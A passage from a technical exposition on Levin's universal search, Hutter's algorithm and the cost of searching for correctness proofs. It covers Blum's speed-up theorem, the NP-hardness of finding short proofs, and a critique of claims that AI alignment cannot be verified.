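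Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. He asks whether every algorithm for a problem like colouring graphs with three colours can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of graphs, or whether some algorithm can't be sped up this way. Trevisan's theorem doesn't settle this, because a program with one answer written into it is unusually fast on only one input, and Levin requires a single program that is faster on infinitely many. He is optimistic because human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet can prove Fermat's last theorem, so he thinks they must contain some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing, though he calls his view of how they manage it "just a feeling". This is weak evidence, since people remember the problems that mathematicians have solved, and there may be many more that they couldn't solve.

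### Answers that are hard to check

Universal search checks the output of many wrong programs before it reaches a right one, so it is useful only if checking is quick. Hutter gives matrix multiplication as an example where checking is slow. He knew of no way at the time to verify a product of two n × n matrices in less than the c × n^2.81 steps that Strassen's method takes to compute it. Universal search would repeat that work for every candidate, making it much slower than multiplying the matrices directly. The example applies only if the check must be certain, because a randomised test by Rūsiņš Freivalds checks a product in about n² steps with a small chance of error.

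For other problems, no quick check is known. A satisfying assignment shows that a formula is satisfiable, but if a program outputs "unsatisfiable", no known kind of short certificate would confirm that answer in every case.

Checking is even harder when the specification covers long-run behaviour, such as a controller never letting a machine overheat. A finite run can reveal a failure but can't show that the controller will never fail. If we want the controller with the best average results over ten years, each test takes ten years. Chance adds another difficulty, as *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out in adapting the method to tasks and programs with random behaviour. One success may be luck, so the search has to repeat its tests, and the same program may take a different number of steps each time.

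Test runs can't confirm that a program is correct on every input, but universal search can look for a program together with a proof of its correctness, using a proof checker to test each output. This is another way to search for provably correct programs, and it examines proofs in order of Kt instead of length. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can use a version of universal search to look for proofs about its own code.

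### Practical versions

Schaul and Schmidhuber keep the phased algorithm and change the programming language. Their language gives short codes to programs that people expect to work well in some field, and it can leave out most others. A "program" may be just a setting for an existing solver or a seed for its random number generator. The search is then optimal only among the programs the language can express, and the factor grows as the language becomes more general.

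This can help a lot when a solver's running time depends on its random seed. Suppose a solver takes one second with half of the seeds and 1,000 seconds with the rest. With a single random seed, it takes about 500 seconds on average. If we run it with many independent seeds at once, giving the first seed half the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the average falls to about 12 seconds, because one of the early seeds is very likely to be fast.

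Schaul and Schmidhuber's main test combined two existing programs for satisfiability. G2WSAT, which makes local changes to a trial assignment, is fast on satisfiable formulas but never halts on unsatisfiable ones. Satz-Rand handles both kinds but is much slower. The code 11 stood for Satz-Rand, and the codes 01, 001, 0001 and so on stood for G2WSAT with different seeds. Satz-Rand therefore got a third of the time, the first seed of G2WSAT got another third, and all the other seeds shared the rest.

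They ran the combination on 100 formulas with 250 variables, half of them unsatisfiable, and averaged the results over 20 runs. By construction, it was never more than three times slower than the better of the two solvers. Unlucky seeds also affected it much less than G2WSAT alone. A factor of 3 is tiny compared with those in the table, but people had already written both solvers, and the search only had to divide time between them. For the unsatisfiable formulas, it relied on Satz-Rand being correct, since it had no quick way to check that a formula was unsatisfiable.

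More recent versions search through sequences of actions instead of programs. *From Levin's Universal Search to Policy-Guided Tree Search* (Li, 2026) follows this line of work. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau et al., 2018), a policy assigns each sequence of actions a probability, which replaces the share 2^(−l(p)). The number of positions the search examines is at most the length of a solution divided by its probability. Pendurkar (2026) took the probabilities from language models and tested the method on stacking blocks, logical questions and sorting lists. With four models and a fixed number of queries, it was at least as accurate as other search methods. However, the guarantee depends on the probabilities. If the model gives every solution a probability of less than one in a trillion, the bound is as bad as the one for a 40-bit program.

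## Hutter's algorithm: searching for proofs of correctness and of speed

Universal search runs many wrong programs alongside the right one, so its running time on every input includes the factor 2^l(p). If the machine first found a proof that a program is correct, it could run that program alone. The basic search finds such proofs, but it stops at the first program it proves correct, however slow, unless the specification includes a suitable time bound.

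Hutter's algorithm of 2002 combines the two methods. It takes an input x and a description p* of the function to compute. It lists proofs that various programs are correct and fast, while running the program with the lowest time bound proven so far. The description can be a formal specification with exactly one acceptable output for each input, or a correct but slow program, such as the counting program for integer square roots. If the description is a slow program, the algorithm can run it from the start.

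### Three processes

The algorithm runs three processes at once. They share a list of pairs (p, t), where p is a program and t is a second program that computes a time bound for p.

```
list := empty;  best := p*;  bound := infinity

Process A (10% of the time):
    for each text, in order of length:
        if the proof checker accepts it, and its last line is
           "for every y, p(y) = p*(y) and p takes at most t(y) steps":
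            add (p, t) to the list

Process B (10% of the time):
    for all pairs (p, t) on the list, in parallel,
    each with a share 2^(−l(p)−l(t)) of B's time:
        compute t(x)
        if t(x) < bound:  bound := t(x);  best := p

Process C (80% of the time):
    for k = 1, 2, 4, 8, ...:
        run the current best program on x from the beginning, for k steps
        if it halts: output its result and stop A, B and C
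```

Process A is the basic search, except that it never stops and the formula it looks for includes a time bound. A finds the bound together with the program, so nobody has to choose it.

Process B is needed because a time bound is itself a program, and some bounds take a long time to compute. These can't be identified in advance, so B divides its time among all the bounds, as universal search does among programs.

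Process C produces the output, running only p* and programs from the list. If the formal system is sound, these programs all compute the same function, so the output is correct whichever one finishes.

### A run on the integer square root

Let p* be the counting program and let n be 10¹⁸, whose square root is 10⁹. Suppose, unrealistically, that A finds a useful proof early.

1. The list is empty at first, so C runs the counting program for 1 step, then for 2 steps, then for 4, starting again each time.
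2. A finds a proof that the bisecting program agrees with the counting program on every input and takes at most 1,000 × d³ steps, where d is the number of binary digits. It adds the pair to the list.
3. B computes the bound for this input. Since n has 60 binary digits, the bound is 216 million steps. That is less than infinity, so the bisecting program becomes the best program.
4. C is in the middle of a period of 2²⁰ steps, about a million. It finishes the period with the counting program, which has a billion rounds to get through and doesn't halt.
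5. In the next period, of about 2.1 million steps, C runs the bisecting program. This takes about 60 rounds, and squaring a 60-digit number takes about 3,600 steps, so the program halts within the period. C outputs 10⁹ and stops everything.

The bound of 216 million steps was far too high, but this did no harm here, because C stops as soon as the program halts.

If the proof is L bits long, A would need more than 2^L steps in a real run to go through all the texts up to that length. The counting program needs only about √n rounds. So unless n has more than about 2L binary digits, C will finish counting before A finds the proof. On smaller inputs, Hutter's algorithm just runs the counting program, with some overhead.

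### The theorem and its three terms

Let p be any program for which the system proves that p computes the same function as p* and never takes more than t_p(x) steps. Write time(t_p, x) for the number of steps it takes to compute the bound t_p(x). Hutter proved that the algorithm's running time on x is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × time(t_p, x) + c_p

Let L be the length in bits of the shortest proof about p and t_p. Then the fixed cost is

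c_p = 40 × 2^(L+1) × O(L²)

and the factor on the time needed to compute the bound is

d_p = 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p))

Neither depends on x. The theorem holds for every such program, so for each input we can use whichever program gives the lowest total.

The constant c_p comes from process A. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) texts of up to L bits. A text has at most L lines, and comparing a line with the axioms and the earlier lines takes on the order of L steps, so checking the text takes on the order of L². A has a tenth of the time. It therefore adds (p, t_p) to the list by time

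T_A = 10 × 2^(L+1) × O(L²)

The constant d_p comes from process B, which gives the pair a share 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)) of its own tenth. B has computed t_p(x) by time

T_B = T_A + 10 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)) × time(t_p, x)

From then on, the best program has a bound of at most t_p(x). Suppose C is in period k at time T_B. The earlier periods together took about k steps, and C gets 80% of the time, so k is at most about 0.8 × T_B. There are three cases:

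- C halts in period k or earlier, with some other program. All periods through k take fewer than 2k steps, so the total time is at most 2 × T_B.
- C doesn't halt in period k, but the next period, of 2k steps, is long enough for the best program. All periods through that one take fewer than 4k steps, so the total time is at most 4 × T_B.
- The next period is still too short. C continues until it reaches a period longer than the bound. Because the periods double, this one has at most 2 × t_p(x) steps, and all periods through it have fewer than 4 × t_p(x). At 80% of the time, that makes 5 × t_p(x).

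The total is at most the larger of 4 × T_B and 5 × t_p(x), so it is at most their sum. Expanding 4 × T_B gives the factor 40 in both constants.

The derivation assumes that the machine can interrupt programs and switch between them without overhead. Hutter estimates that doing everything in turn would slow A and B by at most a factor of 4 and would not slow C.

The factor of 5 is larger than necessary because the derivation counts the whole of C's last period, although C stops when the program halts. Counting only the steps up to that point gives 3 × t_p(x) steps for C, which has 80% of the time, so the total is 3.75 × t_p(x). Hutter instead gave C a larger share of the time, which reduces the factor to 4 + ε for any positive ε but makes d_p and c_p grow in proportion to 1/ε. In 2002 he could not reduce it further by his method. Schmidhuber then reported in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*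 a personal communication from Hutter that the factor can be smaller than 1 + ε, and the web page for Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* also gives 1 + ε. Later slides for Hutter's course still state the theorem with 5.

### Where the cost has gone

| | Universal search | Hutter's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine must be able to check | Each answer | Proofs about programs |
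| Factor on the running time of p | 2^l(p) | 5 |
| Factor on the time to compute the bound | None | 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)) |
| Fixed cost | None | 40 × 2^(L+1) × O(L²) |

The factor on the running time is small because C runs only one program at a time. The algorithm still does exponential work, but most of it is in process A, which doesn't use x. That work takes the same time for a small input as for a large one, so it adds only a constant to the running time. If we run the algorithm on many inputs, A can save its list and continue where it left off, and Hutter notes that we then spend the time c_p only once.

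Matrix multiplication shows the advantage of Hutter's algorithm over universal search. Universal search doesn't help if checking a product takes as long as computing it. Hutter's algorithm doesn't need to check products because it has a proof that the program is correct. If p* is the standard method, the algorithm multiplies two n × n matrices in at most 5 × c × n^2.81 steps plus lower-order terms, even if nobody knows Strassen's method. If a provably correct method takes on the order of n² log n steps, with a bound that is quick to compute, the algorithm matches it up to the factor 5 and the added terms.

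This advantage depends on having a time bound that is close to the real running time and quick to compute. For the bisecting program, 1,000 × d³ takes almost no time to work out. But Hutter says such a bound may not exist for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. A program's worst-case time is easy to calculate, but the program may be far faster on most inputs.

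One bound is always available, the running time itself, which we can compute by running p and counting its steps. But then time(t_p, x) is about as large as the running time of p, and the theorem gives only

(5 + d_p) × (running time of p) + c_p

So an exponential factor multiplies the running time again. It may be larger than Levin's, because d_p contains the lengths of both p and t_p, and a program that runs p and counts its steps is slightly longer than p. Hutter's earlier design for a general agent, AIXItl, also has an exponential factor, taking on the order of 2^l × t steps per action. It performs at least as well as any agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per action, if a proof of limited length shows that the program doesn't overestimate its future reward.

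Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about asymptotic notation. Schmidhuber agrees that an additive constant is generally better than a multiplicative one, but says that either can make a method infeasible. He gives the example of the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final, who may be only a constant factor slower than the winner but still loses.

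### A variant that claims to avoid the constant

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, by Fouad Chedid, proposes a simpler algorithm. It works in phases of t = 2, 4, 8 and so on. In each phase it goes through the proofs of up to log₂ t bits and computes the time bounds they establish, allowing each computation a limited number of steps. Then it picks the program with the lowest bound and runs it for t steps. Chedid claims a running time of O(L²) × t_p(x), with no exponential term.

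But this can't hold for all inputs. The algorithm doesn't check a proof of L bits until log₂ t is at least L, that is, until t is at least 2^L. Chedid's analysis leaves out this wait because it assumes that the last phase is no longer than t_p(x). Even if the only program with a short enough proof takes just a thousand steps on some input, the algorithm can't run it until t reaches 2^L. Hutter's algorithm would be running p* in the meantime, while Chedid's runs nothing until it has found a proof.

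The assumption can hold only on inputs where t_p(x) is at least 2^L, and there Hutter's factor of 5 is better than one that grows with L². The factor L² is also too low, because it is based on every proof in a phase being no longer than the successful one. The phase includes proofs of up to log₂ t bits, so the time needed to check them keeps growing with t. Chedid's algorithm is easier to describe than Hutter's, but it doesn't remove the exponential slowdown.

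### The fastest program is among the shortest

Fast programs are often longer than slow ones. The bisecting program, for instance, is longer than the counting program. But Hutter showed that a very short program for a function doesn't have to be asymptotically slow.

Let K″ be the length of the shortest program that provably computes the same function as p*. Hutter's second theorem states that some program at most K″ plus a constant number of bits long computes this function within the same time bound as before, with slightly different constants.

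The proof is to run Hutter's algorithm with p′, the shortest program that provably computes the function, in place of p*. The text of the algorithm is the same for every problem, so attaching it to p′ adds a fixed number of bits. The combined program is as fast as any provably correct program, up to the factor 5 and the added terms.

For square roots, we could attach Hutter's algorithm to the counting program. The combined program would not contain the bisecting method, but on large enough inputs it would find that method, or one with a lower proven bound, and use it. A longer program that included the bisecting method would not have to search for it on each run.

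Hutter restricts K″ to provably equivalent programs so that it can be approximated. A machine can list these programs and keep the shortest found so far, whose length approximates K″ from above. Without the restriction, K″ would be the length of the shortest program that computes a given function, which no machine can approximate because it can't decide which programs compute that function.

### Blum's speed-up theorem

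Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program, even if we ignore constant factors. In his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter contrasts this negative result with Levin's theorem, a positive result.

One form of Blum's theorem states that there is a computable function f with the following property. For every program p that computes f, another program q also computes f, and on all but finitely many inputs x,

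time of q on x ≤ log₂(time of p on x)

We can apply the theorem again to q, and so on without end. Hutter adds that the programs in such a sequence get longer and that no machine can compute the sequence. Blum constructed his functions specially to have this property, and nobody needs to compute them in practice.

Suppose p* is a program for such a function f, and let M be Hutter's algorithm applied to p*. If the formal system is sound, M also computes f. By Blum's theorem, some program q is then exponentially faster than M on all large inputs. This is consistent with Hutter's theorem because the system can't prove that q computes the same function as p*. If it could, A would eventually add q to the list, with q's own running time as the bound. M would then be slower than q by at most a constant factor and a constant number of steps, which contradicts the exponential gap between them.

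Hutter's theorem shows how to match every program that a given formal system can prove correct. It doesn't provide a fastest program where Blum showed that there is none. The algorithm depends on the system. If we added the true statement "q computes the same function as p*" as an axiom and built Hutter's algorithm for the larger system, the new algorithm would be exponentially faster than M on large inputs. Blum's theorem would then apply to the new algorithm as well.

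How much we lose by considering only provable programs depends on the problem. Hutter argues that for well-specified problems, people usually invent an algorithm, prove that it works, and can often prove a good time bound too, so the restriction hardly matters. This is reasonable for sorting or multiplication. But people also use fast methods they can't prove correct. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Hutter's algorithm could use this test only if the formal system could prove that the test is correct.

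### Why the system can't prove the algorithm correct

The argument that Hutter's algorithm gives correct outputs is short: every program on the list comes with a proof that it computes the same function as p*. But as van Emde Boas pointed out, the formal system in which A searches for proofs can't prove that the algorithm is correct.

The argument works only if the system's proofs can be trusted. An inconsistent system would prove, for example, that a program which always outputs 0 computes integer square roots and takes no steps. A would add this program to the list, and C could then run it and output 0 for every input. A proof that the algorithm is always right has to exclude this possibility.

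As with the basic search, such a proof would show that the system is consistent, which the system can't prove about itself. Hutter therefore calls his argument for correctness a "meta-proof", which people can follow but can't write as a proof within the system.

There are trivial exceptions, such as when p* always halts within a few steps. C then finishes running it before A can find any proof, and the system can verify this directly. For functions that take longer to compute, a stronger system may be able to prove the algorithm correct. Standard set theory can do so when A searches the proofs of ordinary arithmetic, because set theory proves that arithmetic is sound.

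Hutter did not notice the problem at first. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2000), the first version of the paper, claimed that the fast, short program is "provably equivalent" to p*. The 2002 version says only "equivalent" and credits van Emde Boas. The correction also affects what "among the shortest" means. K″ is the length of the shortest program that the system can prove correct. The fast program's length is close to K″, but the fast program has no such proof.

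## Why the search is infeasible, and whether a general shortcut exists

For a proof of L bits, Hutter puts the fixed part of his algorithm's running time at 40 × 2^(L+1) × O(L²) steps. The O(L²) omits a constant factor. If we take that factor to be 1, which is probably too low for a real proof checker, we can estimate how many steps blind search needs. Blind search tries texts in order of length, with no information about which are promising.

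| Length of the shortest proof | Steps | Time at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 2 × 10²⁰ | 4 minutes |
| 75 bits | 2 × 10²⁸ | 540 years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁶ | 32 billion years |
| 200 bits | 5 × 10⁶⁶ | 2 × 10⁴¹ years |
| 375 bits | 9 × 10¹¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁹⁴ years |

The largest supercomputers run at roughly 10¹⁸ steps a second, if one arithmetic operation counts as a step. The universe is about 14 billion years old. Even without the factor of 40, which comes from the way the algorithm divides its time, finding a 100-bit proof would take 800 million years.

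A hundred bits also holds only about 12 characters of text in an ordinary encoding. The last line of a correctness proof contains the program, and the bisecting program for square roots has about 140 characters, which take up 700 bits at 5 bits per character. The counting program needs only about 200 bits, but the rest of the proof has to fit too.

### Physical limits

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many elementary operations all the matter in the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. By a theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, the number of operations a physical system can perform per second is at most proportional to its energy. The matter within the horizon has an energy of about ρc² × c³t³, where ρ is the density of matter, c is the speed of light and t is the age of the universe. Dividing by Planck's reduced constant ħ gives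 the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ

With a density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 13.8 billion years, this comes to 8 × 10¹¹⁹, which agrees with Lloyd's rounded figure of 10¹²⁰, or roughly 2⁴⁰⁰. In the table, the search uses up this total at 375 bits, or 47 characters.

Lloyd's estimate covers only the past. But in his model the total number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so when the universe is a thousand times older, the search could reach proofs only about 20 bits longer.

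Schmidhuber remarked that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense within this universe, and quoted Levin as saying that only "math nerds" would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite. This threshold is generous, at more than 10³⁰ times Lloyd's total. Schmidhuber also imagined a computer as heavy as the sun, with each kilogram performing 10⁵¹ operations a second, close to the physical limit. In one minute, it might find a 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. Finding a 300-bit program with the same running time would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as long. He expected such searches to remain impossible for centuries, because the speed of light limits how quickly the computer could gather more mass.

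Faster hardware helps little, because each doubling of speed adds only about one bit to the length of proof we can find. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate was that all the computers built by 2001 had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations. That is enough to find proofs of 84 bits, and a million times as much computing would add about 20 bits. A quantum computer could roughly double the lengths in the table by using Lov Grover's algorithm, which searches N candidates in about √N steps.

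In *POWERPLAY* (2011), Schmidhuber explained that people don't use universal solvers for everything because most real problems are so small that the constant slowdowns can make these solvers infeasible. Matrix multiplication shows how large a problem would have to be. The standard method takes about 2n³ operations for two n × n matrices, so it reaches 10³⁶ operations when n is about 8 × 10¹¹ and each matrix has about 6 × 10²³ entries. Lloyd estimated that all the world's computers in 2001 could store at most about 10²¹ bits.

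### How long real correctness proofs are

Proofs about real software are much longer than 375 bits. One of the best known, completed by a team in Australia in 2009, shows that the code of seL4 follows a formal specification. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the kernel's size at that time as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. People wrote it by hand, and a machine checked it.

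As the team added features and proved more properties, the proof files grew to about 500,000 lines by 2015. The seL4 *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million.

CompCert is a verified compiler. It translates source code into processor instructions, and Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes the proof that this translation preserves a program's meaning. Any safety property proved for the source code therefore also holds for the compiled code. A common estimate is 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of compiler code. The version documented in CompCert (2025) produces code for four families of processors, and its correctness proof is written entirely in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs.

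Even if each of the roughly 200,000 lines in the 2009 proof for seL4 contained only one bit of information, blind search would have to go through about 2^200,000 candidates, a number with some 60,000 digits. The shortest proof may be much shorter, since nobody was trying to minimize the length of this one. But its length would have to be less than 1/500 of even this low estimate for the search to fit within Lloyd's total. The lines are also instructions to a proof assistant, which expands them into many smaller steps, so a search through those steps would have to find an even longer text.

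The length of a proof doesn't make it less trustworthy, because a small, independently written checker can go through the whole proof. Gernot Heiser, one of the leaders of the seL4 project, pointed this out in *seL4 kernel is formally verified* (2009). He saw the length as a measure of effort, and he considered verification out of the question at the time for kernels bigger than a microkernel like seL4.

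The people who wrote these proofs didn't go through every shorter text first. A general method would have to do as well for every specification, but the shortest proof may be too long to write down, and even a short proof may be hard to find.

### Proofs too long to write down

No computable function of a specification's length bounds the length of its shortest correctness proof, just as there is no computable bound on the length of a statement's shortest proof. Suppose the formal system is sound and includes elementary arithmetic. For a program *a* and an input *i*, consider the specification that accepts the output 0 if *a* halts on *i*, and accepts no output otherwise.

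If *a* halts on *i*, the system can prove that it does by following the run, so it can prove that the program "output 0" is correct. If *a* never halts on *i*, no program meets the specification, so a sound system can't prove that one does.

A computable limit on the length of these proofs would therefore let us decide the halting problem by checking every text up to that limit.

The proof works for any computable function, however fast it grows. If we choose 2ⁿ, some specification has a shortest proof with more than 2ⁿ symbols. The same is true for a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below.

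Stronger axioms can make some of these proofs much shorter. Gödel announced a result of this kind in 1936. For an example, let F be the formal system and take the following sentence, which we can express in arithmetic by Gödel's method:

"This sentence has no proof in F with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

If the sentence had such a proof, checking that proof in F would prove the sentence false, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, the sentence is true. It can be proved in F by checking every text of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, but any proof of it in F has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If we add the axiom that F is consistent, this argument becomes a proof, probably no more than a few pages long.

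Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a short proof that no computable function limits this kind of saving. Let A be the statement that F is consistent, and let B be any statement. If A is an axiom, "A or B" has a proof only slightly longer than the statement B. Suppose that, for every statement F proves, some computable function limited how much longer the shortest proof in F could be than the shortest proof using A. Then we could decide whether F proves "A or B" by checking all texts up to that limit.

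But F proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from F together with the negation of A. Since F can't prove A, it stays consistent when the negation of A is added. No machine can decide which statements follow from a consistent system with this much arithmetic, so the supposed limit can't exist.

A search through the proofs of a stronger system may therefore succeed much sooner on some specifications. But the stronger system also has no computable limit on the length of its proofs, and a new axiom might be false. In practice, correctness proofs don't seem to be long because of weak axioms. The seL4 team used higher-order logic, which is much stronger than elementary arithmetic, and still needed 200,000 lines of proof.

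### Short proofs that are hard to find

On 20 March 1956, Gödel wrote to John von Neumann asking how many steps a machine needs, in the worst case, to tell whether a formula has a proof of length n, and how fast that number grows with n. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

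Gödel thought that such slow growth was quite possible. Von Neumann died in February 1957, and no reply is known.

A method that could find a proof of n characters in n² steps would be far faster than blind search. If the lines of the 2009 proof for seL4 average 40 characters, the whole proof has about 8 million characters. The method would find it in 6.4 × 10¹³ steps, which would take less than a day at a billion steps a second.

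Gödel's question is closely related to whether P equals NP. In a version for correctness proofs, we are given a specification S and a limit of n symbols, and must decide whether some text within the limit proves that a program meets S. This problem is in NP because the proof is a certificate that a machine can check in time polynomial in n.

Deciding whether a short enough proof exists is also at least as hard as satisfiability. Given a formula φ, let the specification S accept exactly the assignments that make φ true. If φ is satisfiable, a program that prints a satisfying assignment meets S. The proof only has to evaluate φ on that assignment, so its length is polynomial in the length of φ. If φ is unsatisfiable, no program meets S, and a sound system has no proof that one does. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether a short enough proof exists would therefore solve satisfiability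 in polynomial time. Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and so to the proof problem. Since the proof problem is itself in NP, it is NP-complete.

Accepting a proof somewhat longer than the shortest doesn't make the problem easy either. When φ is unsatisfiable, there is no proof of any length, so a fast method for finding longer proofs would still distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

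Factoring is a practical example of a short proof that is hard to find. Many encryption systems use a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose a specification requires a program that outputs one of those primes within a billion steps. A program that prints a stored copy of the prime meets this specification, and its proof needs little more than one division, but nobody knows a feasible way to find the prime. Trial division is easy to prove correct but far too slow for the time limit.

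If P equals NP, a machine could find a proof of n symbols in time polynomial in n, choosing one symbol at a time as it would choose the values in a satisfying assignment. Levin's universal search would then also find such proofs in polynomial time, though with an enormous constant factor.

Even so, the method might take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which would make it useless in practice. It also could not produce a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, or determine whether a statement has a proof when we set no limit on the length. If P does not equal NP, as most researchers expect, no method finds short proofs in polynomial time in every case, though one might succeed in most of the cases that matter to us.

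Finding proofs is hard even in very weak systems. Resolution is a system for showing that formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" are unsatisfiable. Its only rule is that "y or z" follows from "x or y" and "not x, or z". A refutation applies this rule until it reaches a contradiction.

The earlier argument relied on some specifications having no proof, so it doesn't work here, because every unsatisfiable formula has a refutation. But Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that unless P equals NP, no algorithm finds refutations in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. They translated a formula φ into a second formula, which roughly states that φ has a short refutation. If φ is satisfiable, this statement is false, and a satisfying assignment for φ gives a short refutation of it. If φ is unsatisfiable, the second formula has no short refutation.

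Resolution proofs can also be very long. In 1985, Armin Haken showed that resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. A system that allows induction on n can prove this in a few lines.

### Would faster checking help?

Hutter speculated that transparent proofs might shrink the constants in his algorithm. László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Levin and Mario Szegedy introduced this kind of proof in 1991. It is written so redundantly that any error affects much of the text, and a checker can detect the error with high probability by reading a few random places. Hutter thought that exponentially faster checking would reduce both constants to their logarithms. For a proof of 100 bits, the fixed number of steps, c_p, would fall from 10³⁶ to about 120.

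But faster checking doesn't reduce the number of candidates. Checking accounts only for the factor L² in the formula for c_p, which is 10,000 for a 100-bit proof. If each check took a single step, the search would still need about 10³² steps, or 3 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

A blind search through transparent proofs would have more candidates, because the redundant form is longer. The machine could instead list ordinary proofs and convert each one, but it would then have to read each proof in full, which would eliminate the saving. The other constant, d_p, comes from dividing the computing time among the programs that calculate time bounds, not from checking proofs.

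Another reason to doubt the suggestion is that it would imply that P equals NP. The logarithm of c_p is roughly L, so if the suggestion worked, Hutter's algorithm would find a proof of L bits in about L steps. Gödel described this kind of machine in his letter, and it could exist only if P equals NP. Transparent proofs are useful for checking a long proof that someone has already found.

### Can verification be sound, complete and tractable?

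In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no method for verifying general AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound method never approves an unsafe system, a complete method approves every safe one, and a tractable method runs in polynomial time.

If the environment is a single finite structure, exhaustive search can always determine whether the system is safe. But for some safety properties, no general method can do this in polynomial time unless P equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the system has to be safe in every finite environment, no algorithm can determine in general whether it is.

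The second case relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any program, we can write a logical sentence that describes a halting run of the program as a finite table. The sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. A method that could decide which sentences are true in every finite structure could therefore decide the halting problem.

This rules out a single polynomial-time procedure that gives the right answer for every system and every safety property in a very expressive language. That is unsurprising, since such a procedure would have to decide the halting problem. The paper also overstates the first case by claiming that if P differs from PSPACE, every method takes at least exponential time. That assumption rules out polynomial-time methods, but not methods that are slower than polynomial and faster than exponential.

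We can still have soundness and tractability if we give up completeness. A proof checker does this by approving a system only if it comes with a valid proof, so it rejects safe systems that come without one. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program has to attach such a proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version in which an AI system has to supply a proof before acting, and notes that the system then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. The basic search is incomplete in a similar way, and it is also intractable.

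The result also doesn't show that any particular system is impossible to verify. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this for a fixed system in a fixed finite environment, but claims that a system can have a lasting guarantee only once its behaviour stops changing. The argument is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a rule for self-modification preserves safety.

But we can construct a simple counterexample. Suppose that a program is safe if its output is always below 100. The system modifies itself by running its current version on the input 0 and looking at the output v:

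- If v is less than 49, the next version always outputs v + 1.
- If v is 49, the next version always outputs 0.
- If v is more than 49, the next version always outputs 1,000.

This rule turns a program that always outputs 60, which is safe, into an unsafe one. By Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its safety. But if the first version always outputs 0, later versions output 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 49, then start again at 0. A proof of a few lines shows that all these versions are safe, even though the behaviour never stops changing.

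### Do worst cases matter?

These hardness results are all about worst cases, so someone could object that they have little bearing on ordinary software, because programmers can write programs that are easy to prove correct. An operating system's specification doesn't need to depend on whether some arbitrary program halts. The proofs for seL4 and CompCert are only about 27 and 10 times as long as the code they cover, far below the growth in the worst cases. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet modern solvers often handle industrial formulas with millions of variables.

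This is a good reason not to conclude that automatic verification is hopeless, but it doesn't help blind search. Blind search takes about 2^L steps to reach a proof of L bits, even a routine one, so it still couldn't find the easy proof for the bisecting program.

The examples of verified software are also a biased sample, because they include only projects that people finished. The developers chose the design, simplified the code and supplied the main ideas of the proof. A machine that starts with only a specification has to find all of this itself, and for some specifications, such as the one for factoring, there is no easy program to choose.

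For many useful specifications, though, a little information can replace most of the search. For example, Marché supplied the invariants and some hints for his square-root programs and left the rest to automatic provers.

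## Ways to speed the search up: structure, reuse and learned guidance

Guided search uses rules, earlier solutions or a trained model to decide which candidates to try first. The oldest methods take their rules from the structure of proofs and programs.

### Reading a program off a proof

The basic search looks for a text that contains both a program and a proof about it. Deductive synthesis looks only for a proof that an acceptable output exists, and then extracts the program from that proof. For the integer square root, the statement to prove is:

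for every n there is an r such that r² ≤ n < (r + 1)²

We can prove this by induction. If n = 0, then r = 0 works. For a larger n, let m be n/4 rounded down, and suppose that s is the root of m, so that s² ≤ m < (s + 1)². Then (2s)² ≤ 4m ≤ n. Since m and (s + 1)² are whole numbers, m + 1 ≤ (s + 1)², so n < 4(m + 1) ≤ (2s + 2)². The root of n is therefore 2s + 1 if (2s + 1)² ≤ n, and 2s otherwise.

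Each part of the proof becomes a part of the program. The value for n = 0 becomes the base case, the assumption about m becomes a recursive call, and the comparison becomes a conditional:

```
root(n):
    if n = 0: output 0
    s := root(n / 4, rounded down)
    if (2s + 1)² ≤ n: output 2s + 1
    otherwise: output 2s
```

For n = 17, the program calls itself on 4, then 1, then 0. The roots come back as 0, 1, 2 and finally 4.

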